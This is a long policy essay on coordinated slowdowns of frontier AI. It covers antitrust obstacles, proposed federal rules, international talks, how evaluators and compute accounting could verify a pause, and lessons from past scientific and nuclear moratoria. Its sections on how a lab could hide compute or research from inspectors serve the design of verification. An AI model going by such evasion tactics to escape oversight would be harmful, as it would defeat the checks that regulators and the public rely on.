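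Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October. He describes the exemption they sought as broad enough to permit a coordinated slowdown, not just conversations. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver".

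On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when the leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. They also cite the July staff statement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the companies control its safety.

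The case looks difficult to win. The July statement asked the government to act, and publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down isn't the same as promising to do it. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Legal 500 reported that in a lawsuit over Google's search agreements, a judge dismissed consumers' claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers could face the same objection, especially because the labs kept releasing new models all autumn.

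But even a weak case can make labs more cautious. A losing defendant pays private plaintiffs three times their losses, and their lawyers can demand internal records of the talks that Lehane described. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, though that decision doesn't settle whether there was an agreement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

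### Ways to cooperate under existing law

Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more legal room than the argument about a waiver suggests. The simplest option is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The labs would describe a planned agreement, and the department would tell them whether it currently intended to challenge it. A favourable letter would help, but it wouldn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The letter also depends on who runs the department, and three people led its antitrust division between January and September 2026.

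General guidance would help with the easier kinds of cooperation. Under a joint statement from 2014, companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, and Woodward's department was considering an update for AI. But Mondaq points out that the statement leaves open whether rivals may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government's broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have been the natural place to look, but the agencies withdrew them in 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement only in February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026).

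Labs could also write safety tests through a standards body, and Business Today reported that they were planning one. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to standards bodies and joint research. Courts must judge such work under the rule of reason, and those who notify the government in advance are liable only for actual damages. But the Act generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts a partner's other research, as a pause does. A standards body dominated by a few labs might also set tests that only those labs could afford.

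The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to help national defence, and those that follow an approved agreement have a legal defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement wouldn't achieve the purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. A joint pause would probably qualify only if the president considered the danger a matter of national defence. But Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

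European Union law raises the same problem. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, and officials can act against "concerted practices" or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes. In 2021 the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made cars dirtier, a pause is meant to make AI safer. Article 101 does allow a restriction that is indispensable for technical or economic progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit and competition survives. Labs might be able to defend a short pause tied to a failed test on those grounds, but an open-ended slowdown would be much harder to defend.

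The surest solution is legislation. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt competition. Labs may therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown that they couldn't lawfully agree to among themselves.

### Amodei's five principles

A law would also bind a lab that didn't want to join, so Alder would have much less reason to doubt that Birch would pause. The democratic argument for a law is that the whole public bears the risk of an AI catastrophe but has no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by thezvi.

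In November he proposed five principles for a federal law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on summaries in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What labs would have to do | What officials would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Whether the assessment is good enough |
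| Testing and auditing | Let an agency or licensed outsiders test for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control dangers | Whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, whether to block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly an employee's access | Who is independent and competent enough |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work | Which models count, and whether to lengthen the wait |
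| Pacing | Keep safety in step with capability | Where to set the thresholds, and when to block a lab that has passed one |

The November version adds the power to block training. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could stop or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Labs could still have used that model internally. Extending the regulator's power to training makes sense if the greatest danger is an unreleased model that helps to build its successor.

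The speed limit could also become stricter without another vote in Congress. The agency could extend the wait "substantially", so a period that starts at 60 days might eventually become a year, which would come close to a pause in recursive self-improvement.

Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures Project support the first three principles but disagree with the fifth. They would ideally limit risk itself, but they think that for now a cap on the computing power used for AI research would work better than thresholds that depend on judging a lab's safety. Amodei suggests that an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, might set the thresholds. OpenAI's proposal of the same day did not name an enforcer.

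Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to go much further. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models until safety catches up, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company were also defending a lawsuit accusing them of agreeing to slow down. A court order to pause would at least avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't be agreeing to anything.

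### What Washington has done

The federal government's main step in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of the reported terms requires a lab to slow down.

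The accord may still matter after an accident. On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo on how companies should handle AI under existing law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo cited the accord's advice on internal controls and said companies should be ready to explain their AI tools to prosecutors. Prosecutors might therefore be less sympathetic to a lab that signed the accord and ignored it. But the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, so it isn't offering to decide when training should stop.

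Congress may be more willing to regulate AI now that the Democrats, who promised to do so, have won control in the November elections. But Trump could veto a bill, and Amodei notes that legislation can take several years, during which AI changes completely.

### An agreement with China

A US law can slow every American lab but not Chinese ones, and Lifland and his colleagues think this limits what Amodei's principles can achieve. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and they take him to mean that a domestic slowdown would be enough. They expect the necessary safety research to take years longer than the American lead will last, so they think only an international agreement would probably provide enough time.

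The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, the American lead could provide a good part of that time. If the problem takes ten years to solve, a lead of six to 12 months hardly matters, and even a perfect American law would not provide enough time.

Huamani and Chan reported that Amodei wants international agreements and ranks them by difficulty. He thinks countries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models for such dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A shared limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and a general slowdown or pause would be hardest.

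So far the two governments have agreed mainly to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November. At the end of that month, Amodei wrote an essay praising the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but he mentioned no limit on either country's AI. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

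China also has reasons to distrust an American plan for restraint. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. The state newspaper China Daily compared his September proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on training, but doing so would give up part of the lead that protects the United States if the agreement fails.

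### The danger of a government off switch

Amodei admits in his June essay that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to control. He thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Officials now have better evidence, but they would still depend heavily on the labs for data and expertise. thezvi asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether a given report is good enough. Lifland and his colleagues expect disputes over which models to block, whatever procedure Congress writes. They still prefer a government process to letting each company weigh the public's risk against its own profit.

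Abuse of power is a more serious worry. Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who compared Amodei's plan to Skynet, complains that the plan covers aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker. An official who can stop a lab from training can also threaten to do so for other reasons, perhaps because the company criticised the president or refused a military contract. Ferguson told a conference that Trump would have the last word on any AI policy, according to Clubic. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites the outlet's earlier report that Gail Slater, a former head of the antitrust division, lost her job after lobbyists appealed to her superiors. Neither account is reassuring about how a regulator would behave when a powerful company objected to its decision.

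Le Pogam's complaint isn't entirely fair to Amodei. The June essay says that any power to block models must be limited to four risks (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse) and needs protection against political favouritism. The November essay calls for a defined administrative process. Amodei also warns at length that governments could use AI for mass surveillance or to seize power, so it matters who besides the labs has to obey a pause. If a law stopped the labs but exempted the army and the intelligence agencies, the most capable AI could end up with the institutions citizens have most reason to fear.

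Congress can reduce the danger by leaving officials less to decide. The power to block a model for "unacceptable risk" gives them wide discretion. A fixed waiting period for every frontier lab gives them much less, because its length doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the company. The rule would still need a definition of a "much more capable" model, and someone would have to decide which research qualifies for the safety exemption. If labs had to ask permission for each exempt project, an official could favour one company over another.

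## Whether rivals can check that a pause is real

Whether a pause is required by law or promised voluntarily, someone must be able to tell if a lab is breaking it. Customers notice when a product isn't released, but they can't see a training run, a research programme or how the lab's own staff use a model.

In November 2026 the public learned that Anthropic had three unreleased models. It had finished training one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. This broke no promise, because Anthropic had paused training only in some of its riskier RL environments during those months. But anyone who judged the company's pace by its releases would have missed its newest work.

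### What each pause leaves to see

The table lists what an outsider would need to know about each kind of pause. The times in the last column are rough guesses for a lab with no inspector inside.

| What the lab stops | What would confirm it | What could hide cheating | How long it might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Records of what every large group of chips is doing | Running it under another project's name, or in a rented data centre | Months, until the model appears |
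| Later training | Training records and saved versions of the model | Customer traffic, which uses chips in a similar way | Months, or for good if the gains arrive in a routine update |
| Internal use | Logs of who used the model and for what | Claims that staff are using an older model | Indefinitely, unless someone leaks it |
| Release | The model's absence from the market | Private supply to a few customers | Days for a general release, months for a private one |
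| Use during a waiting period | The date training ended and a list of projects using the model | Capability work under the name of safety research | Indefinitely |

Pretraining is the easiest kind of training to check, because it usually occupies thousands of chips for weeks while they constantly exchange data. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because much of it consists of the model generating answers, as it also does for customers.

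A waiting period has an extra weakness because it begins only when training ends. A lab could use an unfinished version of the model for research in the weeks before that, unless the rule also covers unfinished versions.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Most of the evidence in the table is inside the company, so the obvious solution is to give an outsider access to it. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing. They would check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the lab trains its models. That role is broad enough to include checking a pause.

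Anthropic published its terms for METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

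Excluding model architecture from what evaluators can see could make a pause in research harder to check. A better architecture can make a model much cheaper to train, and an evaluator who can't see the design may not recognise the improvement. The exclusion matters less for a pause in pretraining, because the evaluator mostly needs to know what the chips are being used for.

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a removal without revealing the information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. CNA reported that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. An evaluator on those terms couldn't warn a rival about a broken pause if Anthropic objected.

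METR is only partly independent of the labs. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but the labs give it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to METR's *Featured Research*. The labs also choose their evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them. An evaluator that wants to keep studying frontier models therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

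Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks because the banks know more about their own risks than outsiders do. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. His objection is weaker for a narrow question, such as whether one large training run has begun, and stronger for a secret project, because nobody would hand over its documents.

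Bank examiners also have legal authority. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them home, and lying to them can be a crime. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. A pause agreement would therefore need to settle what happens after an evaluator reports a breach.

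### What evaluators have found

METR had been studying Anthropic for two months before the company announced these terms. In a separate project from 12 August to 29 October, METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development of new models. Enforcing a slower pace would require a similar measurement.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code and about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the score of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025.

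The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Taking its other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

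The estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if automation is still accelerating the work. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included models the public hadn't seen, so a rival relying on public information would have underestimated Anthropic's speed.

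METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR's independence isn't perfect, but an evaluator that has twice publicly contradicted Anthropic on this subject is worth having.

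The public still has to take a lot on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the acceleration would give other developers a "roadmap". This worry is reasonable, because publishing such a roadmap would defeat the purpose of pacing.

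Checking a pause should require less secrecy, because the evaluator could report only whether a named run had started. This would also limit the antitrust risk of rivals sharing plans.

Checking a slower pace would be much harder. Suppose a lab promised to slow from 2 times its old speed to 1.5 times. After 11 weeks of unusually good access, METR considered both speeds plausible for Anthropic, so it might not have been able to tell whether Anthropic had kept such a promise.

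Evaluators' visits to OpenAI have been shorter. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In October, METR and Redwood announced a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that took two people three weeks, but it did not test whether OpenAI had stopped training.

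No evaluator is known to have publicly confirmed any of the year's pauses. METR's *Updates* lists model tests, incident investigations and reviews of risk reports up to 5 November, but no check of a pause. Anthropic's pretraining delay would be a good first case to check. The six METR employees were already in the building when Amodei announced it, and they could presumably find out whether the run had begun.

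To check a coordinated pause, an evaluator would have to work at several labs. Four rivals have already accepted the same evaluator, though only for a pilot that lasted weeks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Such an evaluator would be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Clubic reported that the METR team embedded at Anthropic doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. A joint pause would require a controlled exception to that rule, so that someone could tell each lab whether the others had stopped.

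### Counting chips

Evaluators could use a lab's computing records to check its claim that it has paused. They would add up the time its chips spent on customers, permitted research and everything else, then compare the total with the chips it owns or rents and the electricity they use. Labs already keep detailed accounts of their computing, as OpenAI showed when it published how it had moved computing power away from Astra in August. The check needs no new technology, but it does require access to every site and rental contract, and someone who can tell whether a job labelled "safety" is really safety work.

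Analysts can estimate the size of a large data centre from satellite images, building permits and cooling equipment, so a very large new site is hard to hide. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. Satellite images could therefore be more useful for checking a pause in data centre construction than a pause in training.

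Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The lab would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, because they couldn't demand the records of a chip they didn't know about. The method depends on chips that a lab can't tamper with.

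Mauricio Baker and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, another might still catch cheating. They think states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it.

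Labs that wanted to pause together in early 2027 could check on each other using computing records, embedded evaluators, interviews and whistleblowers, but they couldn't yet rely on tamper-proof chips or monitoring devices. The available methods would probably be enough to catch a large pretraining run at an American lab that lets inspectors in, but not one in a country that refuses them.

### People who might talk

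A lab can keep a project secret only if everyone working on it keeps quiet. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in any month, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it within six months is then about 95% with 50 people and about 45% with ten. The real chances are probably lower, because managers would choose loyal staff and colleagues influence one another. As AI takes over more of the research, projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become a weaker check.

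California's SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. Secret training during a voluntary pause may be neither, so an engineer who reported it might not be protected. Labs could fix this by promising in the agreement not to punish anyone who tells the evaluator about a breach. They could also let evaluators interview staff in private, as METR proposed in October, according to CNA.

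### Why test scores won't settle it

Rivals could look for signs of a pause in published measures of progress, such as the perplexity scores OpenAI has begun to release. Such measures are useful for following trends over a year or more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

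This method can't detect a pause of only a few weeks. At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is too little to stand out from the index's margins of error.

Figures on code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code as before, and Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could accomplish. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as it used to be, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A lab that wanted to appear slower could stop publishing the figure.

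### Research too small to notice

Inspectors who could find every large training run might still miss small-scale research of the kind Anthropic continued during its pretraining delay. Such an experiment may need only 1% as many chips as a frontier run, or far fewer, and may look just like permitted work.

The gains from such research add up. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, six months of normal research would let a lab train an equally good model with about 40% less computing power. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore allow more capable models every year unless someone kept lowering it.

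*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a deal that would limit training by tracking chips and would also prohibit dangerous research by law. The research ban would be much harder to check than the limit on training, because people can develop ideas without a data centre.

### A rival with a tenth of its chips hidden

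Suppose Alder and Birch agree to stop all work on new capabilities for six months. Alder complies, but Birch secretly keeps using 10% of its computing power for that work and tells the evaluator that those chips are serving customers. How much progress does Birch gain?

The answer depends on how much research slows when it has fewer chips. Suppose Birch normally makes one month of progress per month, and hides a share *h* of its computing power. If research speed is proportional to *h*^*a*, the secret gain is 6 × *h*^*a* months. The table gives the gain for three values of *a*, assuming Birch has the same researchers and ideas as before. The third column covers the case where half of normal progress comes from large training runs, which Birch can't hide, and the last covers the case where inspectors get the hidden share down to 1%.

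| How research depends on chips | 10% hidden | 10% hidden, half of progress needs large runs | 1% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the chips double the speed (*a* = 1) | 0.6 months | 0.3 months | 0.06 months |
| Four times the chips double the speed (*a* = 1/2) | 1.9 months | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| Sixteen times the chips double the speed (*a* = 1/4) | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 1.9 months |

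If Alder began two months ahead, the second column shows that it would keep most of its lead in the first row, keep almost none in the next, and fall behind Birch in the last. In that last case, Birch would gain nearly two months even if inspectors accounted for 99% of its chips.

Nobody outside the labs has a good estimate of *a*. METR's finding that Anthropic accelerated without faster growth in training compute suggests that progress depends on more than chips, which is a reason to worry about the lower rows of the table. But the table probably overstates what Birch could do in secret, because Birch would struggle to keep all its researchers on a hidden project. If it could use only 10% of its researchers as well as 10% of its chips, and research needed the two in fixed proportion, it would gain only 0.6 months for every value of *a* in the table. AI agents could replace some of the missing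 researchers, though they would also use some of the hidden chips.

The gain could grow if Birch used each secret improvement to speed up the next. When the pause ended, Birch could say its unusually good model was a lucky result of safety research, and Alder might never learn otherwise. Still, if Birch had continued openly while Alder paused, it would have gained the full six months. Having to hide removes nearly half of that advantage in the worst case in the table and 90% in the first row.

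### What a weak check does to a lab's choice

A check could deter cheating even if it missed more than half of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder gets 5 by continuing while Birch pauses, 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. Suppose an evaluator who catches Alder does so immediately, and Birch then restarts. If the chance of being caught is *q*, Alder gets 5 − 3*q* on average by cheating. When *q* is more than one third, that is less than the 4 it would get by pausing too.

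However, the speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. If the evaluator catches Alder halfway through the pause, Alder has already gained half the benefit of cheating, so cheating is worth about 3.5 even when caught. The chance of being caught must then be more than two thirds to deter it. Evidence that arrives after the pause, such as a surprisingly strong new model, does not deter cheating unless there is also a penalty.

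A weak check does less to reassure a lab that is already willing to pause. In the assurance game, Alder needed to be 67% sure that Birch would pause, or 50% sure if Alder would always get early warning of cheating. If Alder gets that warning only one time in three, it needs to be about 63% sure. Most of the benefit of a weak check therefore has to come from Birch's fear of being caught, so Birch must know what the evaluator can see, and Alder must know that Birch knows this.

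A more sensitive check can produce more false alarms. If it wrongly flags an honest lab in 5% of months, there is about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm in a six-month pause. If Alder restarts at the first alarm, the pause could collapse even though everyone has complied. The agreement should therefore give the flagged lab a few days to open its records before anyone restarts.

Labs that can't check one another well have good reason to begin with short pauses. With 10% of its chips hidden and *a* at 1/2, Birch would gain about 13 days of progress in a six-week pause and nearly two months in a six-month pause. A lab two months ahead would keep most of its lead through the six-week pause even if its rival cheated in this way.

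## What earlier voluntary moratoria achieved

Scientists and governments have tried voluntary pauses, usually called moratoria, often with less inspection than the labs could now arrange. Some led to lasting rules, while in other cases the other side did not join or the pause ended in a burst of the activity it had stopped.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics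 or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. Two of the eleven signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the technique, so the pause would restrict their own research too.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Since nobody inspected the laboratories, this can only mean that no breach is known. But biologists had little to gain by cheating, because academics get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

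In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk, but to keep a few experiments off limits. The general pause had lasted seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued detailed rules in June 1976. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the suspension from 1974 to 1976, probably because of these later rules.

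Money was becoming important by then. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Early the next year, several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, and one in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The journalist Nicholas Wade exposed the breach in *Science* that September. One breach isn't much evidence that commercial pressure makes researchers less likely to follow the rules, but it came when they had more to gain from speed than in 1974.

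The moratorium put Berg in the middle of a national controversy, and he had doubts about it. In 1977 he said it had been right at the time, but he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

The flu researchers who paused their work in January 2012 partly copied the 1974 moratorium (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*). Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. The US government had asked two journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work (Scientific American, *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research*, 2012). Thirty-nine researchers then agreed that for 60 days they would not make such viruses more transmissible in mammals (Asian Scientist,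 *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days*, 2012).

The pause delayed only follow-up work, because both teams had finished the experiments they wanted to publish. Fouchier admitted that the organisers were also worried about governments stopping the research. As in 1974, nobody inspected the laboratories. But the researchers depended on public money, and the same American institute had funded both studies.

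The 60-day pause lasted a year. The researchers had said they wanted time for discussion, but had not said which decision would end the pause. By October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were citing national safety reviews that had reached different conclusions (*The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*). A Dutch commission still considered an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment adequate, while Canada required the highest level for viruses that could spread efficiently between people. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over because they had achieved its aims in some countries and were close in others (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*), though American-funded work had to wait for American rules. The pause did not prevent government intervention for long.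 In October 2014, the United States stopped funding new research of this kind on influenza and two coronaviruses, and did not resume funding until December 2017.

### Three years without nuclear tests

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower (1958), in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, complained that the promise came in bold headlines and the right to resume testing "in small type". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the announcement still put Washington under great political pressure.

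That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect secret tests. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions of at least one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions of at least five kilotons. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried through more tests in September and October.

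The 1958 nuclear testing moratorium nearly failed in its first week. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union was still testing. He said this released the United States from its promise, but he did not resume testing, and the Soviet tests stopped. If he had resumed at the first violation, there might have been no moratorium.

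The three governments never signed an agreement on the pause, and each could end it on its own. When the American promise was about to expire at the end of 1959, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the country was free to resume testing but would announce it first. Meanwhile, it would continue weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation". Scientists at Los Alamos came close to nuclear testing with small experiments on weapon safety, some of which released a little fission energy, according to the laboratory's report *Hydronuclear experiments*. The three governments had not agreed on a definition that would settle whether these experiments were tests.

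American officials worried that the Soviet Union was testing secretly, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. But the Soviet Union ended the moratorium publicly. It announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume testing, and it tested a weapon two days later. Commanders on both sides had been pressing to resume. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin later said that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country couldn't let it keep that advantage. Labs usually worry that the leader has most to lose from a pause, but the country that considered itself behind ended this one.

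President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days and resumed testing in the atmosphere the next April. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* shows from archival records that British ministers were very reluctant to follow. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, which is more than 50 a year even when averaged over 1959 to 1962. From 1953 to 1958, the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests, or about 39 a year. The counts aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one leaves out underground tests, but the superpowers seem to have more than made up for the tests they missed. The moratorium still spared the world nearly three years of fallout from their testing.

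### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

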